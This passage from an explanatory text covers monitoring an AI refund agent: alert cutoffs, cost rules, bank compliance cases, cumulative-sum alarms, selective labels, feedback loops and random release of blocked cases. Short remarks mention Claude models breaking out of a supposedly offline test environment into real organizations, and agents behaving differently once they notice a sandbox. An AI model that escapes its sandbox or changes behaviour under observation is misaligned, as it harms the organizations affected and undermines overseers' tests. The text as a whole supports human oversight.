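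Raising the cutoff won't move a detector from the first row to the last, because it also lets more bad refunds through. The detector needs better information. One way to provide it is to add a second stage, in which a language model rereads each alert with the full transcript and the warehouse records. Suppose the model dismisses 900 of the 1,000 false alerts and 3 of the 27 true ones. Reviewers would then get 124 alerts, few enough for them to review, and 24 of those would be true.

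A Hong Kong bank does something similar, according to *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by the city's banking supervisor, the HKMA. A machine-learning model scores every alert, staff review the high-risk ones, and the system closes the low-risk ones automatically. The bank checks samples of the closed alerts and tracks how many the model wrongly dismissed. The marketplace would need such checks too, especially if the second stage runs on the same model as the agent, because it could then miss the same flaws in reasoning.

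Precision also changes with the agent's error rate. If a new version makes half as many wrong payments, the same detector will catch about 14 and still raise 1,000 false alerts, so its precision will roughly halve. A manager who sees only the precision might conclude that the monitoring has gotten worse.

There seems to be no reliable industry-wide figure for false alerts in banking. Published results mostly come from single institutions, and many give relative changes. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites a 30% reduction in false positives from AI models, which is hard to interpret without the starting number. It also reports that the model Jullum and colleagues tested at DNB cut manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases. A bank would have to decide whether it could accept missing the other 20%.

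*Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports actual alert volumes for a system that finds money mules. The old rules raised 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61% of them. The new system raised 302 a month and analysts confirmed 89%, so confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. The new system's precision is far higher than any in the refund example, presumably because it judges whole accounts and raises only about ten alerts a day. But the comparison doesn't show how many mules either system missed.

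### Where to draw the line

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold: the company might send every refund with a risk score above 0.8 to a reviewer. This rule is easy to understand, but the number of alerts rises and falls with the scores, regardless of how many reviewers are at work.

*PixSim*, a simulation of Brazil's instant payments, shows that raising the alert cutoff as the review queue grows can fail to reduce victims' losses. The simulated bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the payment goes through if no analyst has reviewed it by then. The simulation compared this queue-aware rule with a fixed rule, which had a constant alert cutoff and a higher cutoff above which it blocked payments without review. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule. With three analysts, they lost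 about 32% and 31%, a difference well within chance, even though 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unreviewed, compared with 12% of the queue-aware rule's.

The fixed rule did well with six analysts largely because it blocked the worst payments without using any of their time. The marketplace could copy this by automatically delaying its most suspicious refunds for a day, which does honest customers little harm. Scheduling also matters, since matching shifts to the times when alerts arrived cut the share of the fixed rule's alerts that expired from 52% to 2% with the same total hours.

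Scores can also bunch at the top. With a much noisier version of *PixSim*'s scoring model, so many payments scored above 0.999, the highest cutoff the queue-aware rule allowed, that 99% of the rule's alerts expired. A language model judge could easily cause the same problem by giving thousands of refunds a score of 95 out of 100.

Taking the riskiest k cases avoids this, except when scores tie. The marketplace ranks all the week's refunds by risk and reviews the top 200, so the work fits the budget. But the rule produces 200 alerts whether the agent made 3 wrong payments or 300. Reviewers therefore mostly check correct payments when errors are rare, and the number of alerts doesn't show when errors have increased.

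A cost rule compares the price of a review with what it is likely to save. If p is the probability that a refund is wrong, the company should review it when:

p > review cost ÷ recoverable loss

If a review costs $20 and the company could recover $500, the cutoff is 4%. If the case is reviewed so late that only a quarter of that money is recoverable, the cutoff rises to 16%.

| Refund | Cutoff if all of it is recoverable | Cutoff if a quarter is recoverable |
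|---|---|---|
| $80 | 25% | 100% |
| $500 | 4% | 16% |
| $2,000 | 1% | 4% |

Recovering a quarter of the loss may be optimistic where money moves quickly. *PixSim* cites official figures showing that Brazil's recovery system returned only 9% of the contested value it accepted as fraud in 2025. At that rate, catching a $500 loss recovers $45, and the cutoff rises to 44%.

The marketplace spends $4,000 a week on 200 reviews, which find 18 wrong payments worth $80 each, or $1,440 in total. Under the rule, it should stop most of these reviews if their only benefit is the money they recover.

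However, one model decides all the refunds, so a confirmed case can expose a fault that would otherwise continue. Suppose one in ten confirmed cases reveals a misread clause that would have caused another 100 wrong payments. Each confirmed case is then worth an average of $800 more, and the cutoff for an $80 refund drops from 25% to about 2%. This is probably the main reason to review an AI agent's small transactions. The same reasoning applies to irreversible harm, such as deleted data, where a late review recovers nothing from the case itself.

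The cost rule requires probabilities that match how often refunds turn out to be bad. Of the refunds that the model rates at 4%, about four in a hundred should be bad, and the company can check this against old cases whose labels have arrived. A language model's stated confidence may be far from the actual rate.

Even a carefully chosen cutoff goes out of date. In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) tested cutoffs on 46,564 Bitcoin transactions labeled as legal or illicit. In calculating loss, they weighted a missed illicit transaction 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alert. For each period, they trained a model on the previous ten periods, chose the cutoff with the lowest loss on the same data, and applied it to the new period. On average, the resulting loss was 1.97 times that of the best cutoff in hindsight at the lower weight and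 2.23 times at the higher.

Part of this gap is unavoidable because no company can choose its cutoff in hindsight. But updating the cutoff on the latest two to seven periods didn't close the gap, and the shortest windows made the losses worse because the cutoff followed noise. The test was also generous in treating the previous period's labels as complete.

Bhatt and Sharma blame the cutoffs more than the model's accuracy, but their results suggest that the ranking also got worse. Among the 1% of transactions ranked riskiest, precision was 82% when they mixed old and new data at random, but 43% when they trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones. A top-k rule would have lost precision too.

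To combine the last two rules, the marketplace can rank refunds by p × recoverable loss and review from the top until the budget runs out or that value no longer exceeds the $20 cost of a review. It should also record how many refunds above $20 it left unreviewed. If that number is usually 400, the company can see what it loses by keeping the review team small.

### How banks tune their alerts

Banks rarely know the probability that a customer is laundering money, so they adjust their alert cutoffs by sampling cases near them. In below-the-line testing, investigators review cases that fell just short of an alert, and in above-the-line testing, they review cases that only just triggered one. If many of the cases below the cutoff prove suspicious, the bank should lower it. If hardly any of those just above it do, the bank can raise it to save review time.

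The marketplace might set aside 10 of its 200 weekly reviews for refunds ranked just below the top 190. After 20 weeks, it would have reviewed 200 of these lower-ranked refunds. If 8 were bad, the estimated share of bad refunds in this group would be about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The company can compare that share with its cost cutoff to decide whether another reviewer would pay for themselves. Overall precision would overstate the benefit of adding a reviewer, because the cases at the top of the list raise the average.

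This sampling covers only refunds that score near the threshold. It would miss a kind of bad refund that the model scores near zero, so the company also needs random audits to catch those (a later chapter covers these audits).

U.S. Bank ignored a clear result from such a test. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank capped the alerts from its six most productive queries so that about 30 investigators could keep up. It then sampled the cases just below the caps. In November 2011, its staff found that half of the cases sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted more alerts, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

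Besides capping alerts, the bank left many unreviewed. In June 2013, wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them. A later search through parts of 2013 and 2014 led to 1,528 late reports, covering $318 million, that the suppressed alerts would have produced. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million and its former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

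A limited review budget doesn't have to lead to failures like U.S. Bank's. The bank had good evidence that its alert threshold was in the wrong place, but managers kept it there because moving it would have meant hiring people. They also hid the alert caps from their supervisor. Both are much harder when a company reports its below-threshold results to someone outside the monitoring team.

Supervisors generally let banks choose their own alert thresholds but expect them to justify the choice. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, managers should document and explain their thresholds, test them periodically, have the system independently validated and assign enough staff. New York's rule, in a 2024 version on Justia, also requires tests before and after a monitoring program goes live. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab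 Emirates, expects a review at least once a year. The banks in HKMA's study reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after events such as a surge in alerts or a new product.

US anti-money-laundering policy is becoming more lenient. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk activity. Under the proposal, if a bank had properly set up its program, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

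OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the supervisor of US national banks, also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Banks face no criticism for departing from the new guidance. It excludes both simple rule-based software and generative or agentic AI, so it offers little help even to a US bank that wants to monitor its own AI agents.

The sampling method carries over easily to AI agents, but the sampling has to be faster than at the banks. If the marketplace replaces its agent every month, sampling ten refunds a week yields only about 40 per version. It should take a larger sample right after each release, much as the Hong Kong banks do after launching a new product. It may also need a separate threshold for each department, since a refund that is unusual for clothing may be ordinary for electronics.

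### What too many alerts do to reviewers

When reviewers are overloaded, alerts expire before anyone opens them, an effect *PixSim* measures. Overload may also make people worse at judging the alerts they do open. The Fraud Detection Handbook warns that investigators may start ignoring alerts, but it does not test this.

Direct experiments on bank analysts seem to be lacking. The closest evidence in this area is Anthropic's test of approval prompts for a coding agent, in which people refused the dangerous command less often the more prompts they had already seen. The effect may be weaker for a trained analyst with a case file, but it probably still exists.

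Penalty cases show analysts' working conditions, but not how those conditions affected their judgment. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, describes another bank that FinCEN penalized, where each analyst reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day, or less than five minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. The officer in charge responded by cutting the number of alerts the analysts reviewed, without properly considering the risk.

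If reviewers miss more when rushed, they can catch fewer bad refunds with a more sensitive monitor. Suppose a team reviews 200 alerts a week, 18 of which are bad refunds, and recognizes 90% of those, or about 16. The more sensitive monitor raises 1,027 alerts, 27 of which are bad refunds. The same team would have about four minutes for each alert instead of 20, and would have to recognize at least 60% of the bad refunds to catch as many as before.

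Grouping related alerts helps reviewers more than asking them to concentrate. If 40 alerts concern the same clause of the returns policy, one reviewer can examine them as a single case. But the company shouldn't discard an alert merely because it resembles an earlier one. U.S. Bank suppressed new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

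### Alarms on totals

Some faults are too weak to make any single refund look suspicious but still raise the weekly total. The chapter on late reports used an alarm that goes off when a cohort has 12 or more reports after its first week, compared with the usual 6. This alarm tests each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small, persistent rise.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one week to the next:

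S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of reports for week t's cohort after one week, and k is a reference value between the normal level and the level the company wants to detect. S starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. A week with more than k reports raises S and a week with fewer lowers it, but never below zero, so a long run of weeks with few reports can't hide a later problem.

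Suppose the company wants to notice a rise from 6 reports to about 10. It sets k at 8 and h at 6:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, x | 7 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Change, x − 8 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Sum, S | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The alarm goes off in week 6, although no week reached 12 reports. The sum was last at zero in week 1, which suggests that the trouble began around week 2, so the company should start by checking what it changed around then.

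If reports are independent, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 109 weeks. A rule that judges each week separately needs a limit of 13 reports to give false alarms as rarely. If wrong payments rise by half, the chart takes about five weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the single-week rule takes about eight. If they double, both take a little over two weeks, so the chart is mainly useful for detecting small, lasting changes. Like the cohort correction, the chart depends on a stable reporting speed, so a new complaint button would trigger an alarm.

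Each additional test is another chance for a false alarm. A company that runs a test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. Tan and colleagues include it in one of the methods they compare, which tests each input to a model separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the marketplace would have to raise its limit to 16 reports in a single week. Its chance of catching a doubling in the first week would then be 16%, compared with 54% at the old limit of 12.

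The cumulative-sum chart is better suited to weekly checks because the company sets the alarm threshold, h, according to how often it can tolerate a false alarm. The company still has to account for the number of charts. With h at 6, twenty departments' charts would produce nine or ten false alarms a year in total. Raising h to 10 reduces that to about one, but a 50% increase then takes about nine weeks to detect. An alarm on a total usually takes longer to investigate than a single refund, so the company should include these false alarms in its alert budget.

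### Why many copies of one model weaken the statistics

All these limits assume that wrong payments occur independently. That is doubtful for people and much more doubtful for an AI agent, because copies of one model will tend to misread a returns policy in the same way, while different clerks will misread it in different ways and their mistakes will partly average out.

Statisticians measure the effect by calculating how many independent cases would carry the same information:

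effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of decisions, m is the size of each group of similar cases, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. Suppose the 100,000 refunds fall into groups of 100 that depend on the same clause and the same kind of evidence, with a correlation of 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 100,000 decisions provide about as much information as 17,000 independent ones.

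Even a correlation as small as 0.05 changes how the company should read a bad week. If errors are independent, the weekly number of wrong payments averages 30 with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a week with 50 is almost certainly a sign of trouble. With the correlation, the standard deviation rises to about 13, and 50 is only one and a half standard deviations above average.

More decisions may not help much either. If every pair of refunds had the same correlation, as might happen when a fault affects the agent's general judgment, 100,000 decisions would provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

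The company can use its past weekly error counts to estimate how far the errors are from independent. If errors are independent, the variance of the weekly counts is about equal to their average. If the average is 30 and the variance is 180, the divisor is about 6, and the limits on the company's charts need to be much wider. Dependence also affects tests for changed inputs. Tan and colleagues' method compares batches of old and new cases and assumes that the batches are independent.

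Counting the underlying faults as well as the complaints helps with this, because faults are closer to being independent of each other than complaints are. The marketplace can run one chart for faults and another for complaints, but someone first has to work out which complaints come from the same fault.

Correlated errors also affect which refunds are worth reviewing. If the agent misreads a clause in 300 refunds and the monitor gives them all the same high score, a top-200 rule will use all of the week's reviews on one fault, even though three or four would be enough to confirm it. The company should limit how many similar refunds reach the reviewers at once and fill the remaining places with different kinds of cases. It should keep the rest of the 300 on a list for repayment once it has confirmed the fault.

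## Keeping the monitor from learning only from its own alerts

Next month, the monitor will learn from the refunds that reviewers examine this week. If the marketplace reviews the 200 refunds with the highest risk scores, it gets a verdict on each, but it hears about very few of the other 99,800. The company counts a refund as good after 13 weeks without a complaint, even if it was bad and nobody noticed.

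This can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the first confirmed cases happened to involve phones, so the monitor gives high scores to electronics and low scores to cosmetics. Reviewers then examine mostly electronics, find more bad refunds there and add them to the training data. The cosmetics refunds that nobody examined are added too, labeled as good, so the next version of the monitor will rate cosmetics as even safer.

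### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Labels are selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision sent to review or let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced the term with the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers described a similar problem in 1983 as verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, a study of those patients can misjudge the accuracy of the initial diagnosis.

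D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve its loan officers' decisions. When an officer granted a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officer's decision was right, but there was no such record when an officer refused a loan that the model would have granted. Similar applicants who got loans were not a reliable substitute, because the officers may have noticed things they never wrote down.

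The marketplace has the same problem if it lets its monitor block refunds, because it can't see how a blocked refund would have turned out. It therefore can't test a more lenient monitor on old cases, though it can test a stricter one, since it paid the additional refunds that monitor would block and mostly knows how they turned out.

### A card-fraud study with 100 checks a day

Much of the later research on this loop in card fraud builds on *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2017 study by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues. The study describes how a working fraud department gets its labels. Most earlier studies had simplified this process by assuming that every label arrives the next day.

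In their model, a classifier ranks all of day t's transactions, T(t), by their estimated probability of fraud. The alerts are the k riskiest:

A(t) = {x in T(t) : rank(x) ≤ k}

Investigators label every recent transaction on the alerted cards, and these labels are available immediately. Labels for all other transactions arrive after a fixed delay of δ days, when any transaction the cardholder has not disputed counts as genuine. Real disputes arrive at different times, so the fixed delay is a simplification.

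The data covered European cardholders' online purchases, with 21.8 million transactions from 2013 and 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and, in most experiments, that the late labels arrived after seven days.

They suspected that the findings and the late labels posed two different problems. So they trained one model on 15 days of findings and another on eight days of late labels, and averaged the two probabilities:

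P(fraud | x) = 0.5 × P_findings(fraud | x) + 0.5 × P_late(fraud | x)

The table shows the results for 2014–2015. The last column gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine transaction. This measures how well the model ranks all transactions, not just the top few.

| Training data | Alert precision | Ranking of all transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and late labels in separate models, averaged | 0.77 | 0.94 |
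| Findings alone | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Every label from the past week, without delay (an ideal case) | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Findings and late labels pooled in one model | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Late labels alone | 0.57 | 0.94 |

Pooling worked badly because there were about 185,000 transactions a day, so the findings from 100 cards were a tiny part of the data. The findings were very useful when kept separate. Nearly all of them involved transactions that looked suspicious, so a model trained on them learned to distinguish frauds from genuine purchases that resemble frauds, which is the difficult part of choosing 100 alerts. The same model was the worst at ranking ordinary transactions because its training data included so few of them.

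Surprisingly, a model given every label from the past week, which is the ideal case, produced less precise alerts than one given only the investigators' findings. More labels don't necessarily help if most of them are about easy cases.

Even choosing the best weights for each day in hindsight raised precision only slightly over equal weights. Reviewing more cards also raised precision. In the 2013 data, with a 15-day delay, checking 300 cards a day instead of 100 raised precision per card from 0.40 to 0.48, after an adjustment for days with few fraudulent cards.

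The 0.77 figure, though, counts every fraudulent use of a card as a success, and thieves often use a card several times. Counted by card, the averaged models' precision was 0.37, compared with 0.25 for the pooled model. The study also treated undisputed frauds as genuine transactions, so it can't show whether any of the models missed a kind of fraud that nobody reports.

The marketplace could copy this approach, but it would be slow. At a card precision of 0.37, the investigators would find about 555 fraudulent cards in 15 days. The marketplace's reviewers confirm 18 bad refunds a week, so they would need about 31 weeks to find as many. The marketplace will more likely use a language model as the monitor and put some confirmed cases in its instructions. The feedback loop then operates through the choice of examples, and the test of Hodoscope showed that examples can make a strong judge miss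 more.

### Why the standard correction made things worse

Statisticians have a standard remedy for training data that doesn't represent the whole, which is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that are underrepresented. Each reviewed case gets the weight:

w = P(reviewed) ÷ P(reviewed | x, y)

If reviewers check half of the very suspicious transactions and one in 1,000 ordinary ones, a finding from the ordinary group gets 500 times the weight of one from the suspicious group.

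When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied such weights to the model trained on findings alone, its alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The classifier selects transactions because they look fraudulent, so the transactions most likely to be reviewed are also the most likely to be fraudulent. The correction therefore reduced the influence of the most useful training cases. It worked in a control experiment that trained on a random selection of transactions above €500, because the chance of selection depended on the amount and not on whether the transaction was fraudulent.

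Weighting also can't make up for cases that are never reviewed. If the monitor always picks the top 200 refunds, one ranked 5,000th has no chance of review, so the company has no reviewed case at that rank to give more weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even if the data includes everything the decision makers knew. They suggest filling some of the gaps with experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. That is reasonable for a group of doctors, but agreement among many copies of one AI agent is much weaker evidence.

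### Runaway loops

A monitor can have high alert precision and still keep sending reviewers to the wrong place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model of software that decides where police should patrol.

An urn contains red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to that neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same color. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. In the long run, A's share of patrols shrinks toward zero, even though A would get about 48% of them if patrols were in proportion to crime.

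The number of new balls depends on how often the officer visits as well as on how much crime there is. B gets slightly more balls, so the officer visits it more often and it gets even more. If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, instead of converging to an even split.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer patrols. In Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and the officer's discoveries carry equal weight, A gets about 46% of the patrols, which is close to the correct share. If reports carry only 5% of the weight, A's share drops to 29%.

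The marketplace can take this as a reason to keep sellers' complaints in its training data alongside the reviewers' findings. Wrongly refused refunds are more worrying, since few customers report them. If reviewers look for wrong refusals mainly where they found them before, they could end up checking only one department. Ensign and colleagues also assume that people report crime equally well everywhere. If clothing sellers complain more readily than furniture sellers, their complaints will skew the training data too.

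Their remedy is to discard crimes discovered in each neighborhood in proportion to how often the officer visits it. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes the officer discovers in A and 10% of those in B. The remaining discoveries are then proportional to the crime rates. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, the more affected of two neighborhoods should have received 57% of patrols. The original urn model eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected model sent close to 57%.

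This is a form of the weighting that failed in the card-fraud study. It works here because the aim is to estimate how much crime each neighborhood has, not to rank the most suspicious cases. The software also chooses neighborhoods at random, so each has a known, nonzero chance of a visit. A company can therefore use weighted findings to decide how to divide its reviewers among departments, and unweighted findings to train the model that ranks refunds within each department.

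The urn model is much simpler than a real monitor, which can apply what it learns about one kind of refund to another. That may weaken the feedback loop, or it may spread a mistake from one department to all of them.

### Choosing some cases for what they teach

Active learning means choosing cases to label because they are likely to improve the model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that this was feasible in fraud detection. They expected investigators to ignore requests to check transactions that were probably genuine, and every such check takes time away from investigating a likely fraud.

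Some of the same researchers later tested exploration on 12 million card transactions over 60 days, in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018). They again assumed 100 checks a day and used five of them for exploration. Choosing those five at random made the alerts significantly less precise than always checking the riskiest transactions. Choosing transactions the model was uncertain about didn't improve precision either.

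A method that took less work did raise alert precision, by 5.84%. Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random unreviewed transactions to the training data and labeled them all genuine. At the usual fraud rate, only about two of those labels would be wrong, and the model got the ordinary examples that the investigators' findings lacked. The marketplace could do the same with its refunds, but the added labels would also train the monitor to treat any unnoticed fault as normal.

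The poor result for random checks is weaker evidence against exploration than it looks. Random checks are meant to reveal types of fraud that the model has never seen, but five checks a day for 60 days is only 300 checks, too few to expect to find even one fraud.

Over a longer period, never exploring can keep a model from learning. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that updates its fraud model after each investigation. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, the model could fail to learn the true pattern no matter how many claims it saw. When the insurer chose claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probabilities, the model appeared to learn correctly. These results come from simulations, and Revelas and colleagues only conjecture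 the conditions under which they hold in general.

Under their rule, if the marketplace's predictions for a week add up to 30 bad refunds, a refund rated at 3% has a 20% chance of being among the 200 reviewed, and one rated at 0.01% has a chance of about one in 1,500. Every refund has some chance of being reviewed, and the company knows that chance, which it needs for weighting. But it would catch fewer bad refunds this way than by reviewing the 200 with the highest ratings. A sensible compromise is to choose perhaps 180 by rank and 20 at random, with chances set by this rule.

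A company with a new agent has no labels to use for ranking cases. Barata, Leite and colleagues (2021) studied this situation at the fraud-detection company Feedzai in *Active learning for online training in imbalanced data streams under cold start*. Their method can choose its first batch without labels, either at random or by looking for outliers. It then selects the cases least like those already reviewed and, once it has enough examples of fraud, switches to cases whose classification is uncertain. On four sets of card transactions, it improved on random selection by up to 80%. The middle step seems especially useful for AI agents, because operators can't list every way an agent might go wrong. It would send reviewers to the cosmetics refunds they had never examined.

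### Letting some blocked cases through

Blocked cases have no outcomes to learn from, so reviewing more cases doesn't fully solve the problem they create. Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe gives an example (in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018). Stripe trained a fraud model and used it to block payments with a risk score above 50. A year later it trained a new model in the same way, and the new one was much worse. Fraudsters had changed their behavior somewhat, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop. The old model had blocked most of the fraud it detected, so the new one had few examples of that fraud in its training data. Manapat had explained in an earlier talk that training on such data biases a model toward the fraud that the previous model missed.

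Stripe's remedy was to let a small random share of the blocked payments through and see what happened. In the marketplace, suppose the monitor blocks 1,000 refunds and the company releases 50 of them at random. Once the reports are in, 10 of the 50 have proved bad. Each released refund stands for 20 blocked ones, so:

bad refunds among those blocked ≈ 10 × 20 = 200

The monitor therefore wrongly blocked about 800 of the 1,000. With only 50 releases the estimate is rough, and the true number of bad refunds could easily be from 110 to 330. Even so, the company now knows that the monitor is blocking legitimate refunds for hundreds of honest customers. The 10 bad refunds cost the company $800, at $80 each.

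The same figures give an estimate of recall. If sellers and others report another 30 bad refunds among those the monitor never blocked, the monitor stopped about 200 of 230 bad refunds, or 87%. This estimate still leaves out bad refunds that nobody reports.

To train the next model, the company gives each released refund a weight of 20 and every refund that the monitor would have allowed anyway a weight of 1. This increases the weight of suspicious cases, which blocking has made scarce. It therefore avoids the trouble that reweighting caused in the card-fraud study, where suspicious cases were overrepresented and the correction reduced their weight.

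Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the cutoff, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each released payment's weight is 1 divided by its probability of release, so a payment with a probability of 0.2 counts as five. The company has to record this probability, the score, and both the original and final decisions. It can then use the same records to test any number of new models or cutoffs without running a separate live trial for each.

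Very small chances of release make the estimates unstable. Stripe's precision and recall figures for the past 90 days jumped whenever a payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 entered or left the 90-day window, because that payment counted as 10,000 payments. The marketplace could avoid this by never setting the chance below 1%, which would limit the weights to 100.

The company should also release all related attempts together. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat suggests making one random decision for the whole payment session. For refunds, one decision per customer would be safer. If each new request had a separate 5% chance of release, a customer who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. (The next chapter deals with people who deliberately exploit such rules.)

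Tax and colleagues say such a control group is expensive because the company knowingly lets some fraud through. They suggest choosing the exceptions partly by expected cost and uncertainty instead of purely at random. Manapat describes setting a budget for the cost, such as $10,000 of accepted fraud a month. A budget is a good idea for the marketplace too, and the marketplace should also repay any seller who loses money because of the experiment.

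Results from released cases go out of date as well. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no quantity of old labels can guarantee that today's automated decisions are safe, unless the company assumes some limit on how quickly the risk can change. The same old labels are compatible with every current decision being right and with every one being wrong. Deng's method therefore permits an automatic decision only if:

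highest plausible past error rate + assumed change per week × average age of labels in weeks ≤ permitted error rate

For example, suppose the permitted error rate is 2%, past audits suggest a rate of at most 1.2%, and the labels are ten weeks old on average. If the company allows for a rise of 0.1 percentage points a week, the total is 2.2%, which is above the limit, so people have to make these decisions until fresher labels arrive. The company must choose the allowance before it sees the audit results.

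More audits don't always reduce reviewers' work. In Deng's test on one public fraud dataset, which simulated the audits and assumed no change in risk, the method automated 84.4% of decisions. Reviewers still had to handle 24.1% of all cases, made up of the 15.6% that it didn't automate and random audits of the others. Automation started late when there were too few audits, and the audits became the main burden when there were too many.

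### When releasing an action is unacceptable

Random release is reasonable for an $80 refund because the loss is small, the company can bear it, and money can make up for it. Many agent actions fail at least one of these conditions. If an action-level check blocks an agent from deleting a customer's database, the operator can't let one in 20 such deletions go ahead to see whether the customer complains. The same applies to publishing private data or attacking another organization's systems, where the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the experiment.

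One substitute is to replay the blocked action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no damage. Suppose a check blocks 1,000 file deletions in a month. The operator picks 50 at random, runs each one in the sandbox, and compares the files it removed with what the user had asked for. If 35 of the 50 removed only the right files, about 700 of the 1,000 blocks were probably mistakes. The weighting is the same as for released refunds.

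The sandbox has to be properly isolated. The Claude models that broke into real organizations in 2026 were in a test environment that was supposed to be offline. A replay also shows only the effects the sandbox can reproduce. It can show which files a command deletes, but not whether a customer would have returned the goods. If the agent continues working after the replayed action, it may notice that the environment is artificial and behave differently.

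For actions whose effects depend on people, the operator can have a reviewer investigate a random sample of blocked cases without releasing them. The reviewer could phone the customer, ask for more photos and check with the carrier. The reviewer shouldn't see the monitor's score, since a high score would make an innocent explanation harder to believe. The resulting label is the reviewer's opinion rather than an observed outcome, but no seller loses money in getting it.

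An operator can also compare two monitors without letting through anything that both would block. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of bail decisions made with and without AI advice. If the marketplace randomly assigns half of its customers to a new monitor, both halves should contain about the same number of bad requests. Suppose each monitor blocks 10,000 refunds over 20 weeks, and people later report 300 bad payments in the old monitor's half and 240 in the new one's. The new monitor must have blocked about 60 more bad requests and, since both monitors blocked the same number of refunds, about 60 fewer good ones. The operator then knows which monitor is better, but not how many of either monitor's blocks were mistakes.

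That leaves the sessions that no monitor flagged. Here the operator doesn't have to release anything, because the agent has already acted, so it can simply review some of these sessions at random. For rare errors the yield is very low: ten random reviews a week would find one bad refund about every six years, far too few to train a model. Random review works much better for common faults that nobody reports. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of the requests it turns down, ten random refusals a week will reveal a mistake about every two weeks. The reviewers should therefore draw separate samples of payments, refusals and any other kind of session that the monitor rarely flags, and record each session's chance of selection. (A later chapter covers what such samples can prove about the errors that remain.)

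## When the monitored party changes its behavior

The people and agents a monitor watches may change their behavior in response to it. Suppose the marketplace starts asking for a photo with every damage claim above $100, and within a month the number of claims between $90 and $100 doubles. Real damage is unlikely to rise that suddenly in this price range, so some people have probably learned where the limit is.

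Adversarial drift is change that somebody makes to escape detection. Tax and colleagues contrast it with natural drift, which has causes such as the seasons or the COVID-19 pandemic. Fraudsters repeat the attacks that work and drop the ones that fail. They also sometimes retry old attacks to see whether the company still catches them, which is a good reason to keep old cases in a monitor's training data. A company's other checks can cause drift too. If a new login check stops some thieves, a different mix of thieves will reach the payment check, even though none of them was trying to evade it.

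The marketplace can expect roughly the same surge in returns after Christmas as last year. It can't use past years to plan for adversarial drift, because the next change depends on what the marketplace does now. To distinguish adversarial drift from seasonal changes, it could introduce a new check for a random half of its customers. Seasonal changes would affect both halves equally, so a shift in only the checked half would mean that customers are responding to the check. The difference will look too small if customers in one half share tips with customers in the other.

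### How card fraud moved online

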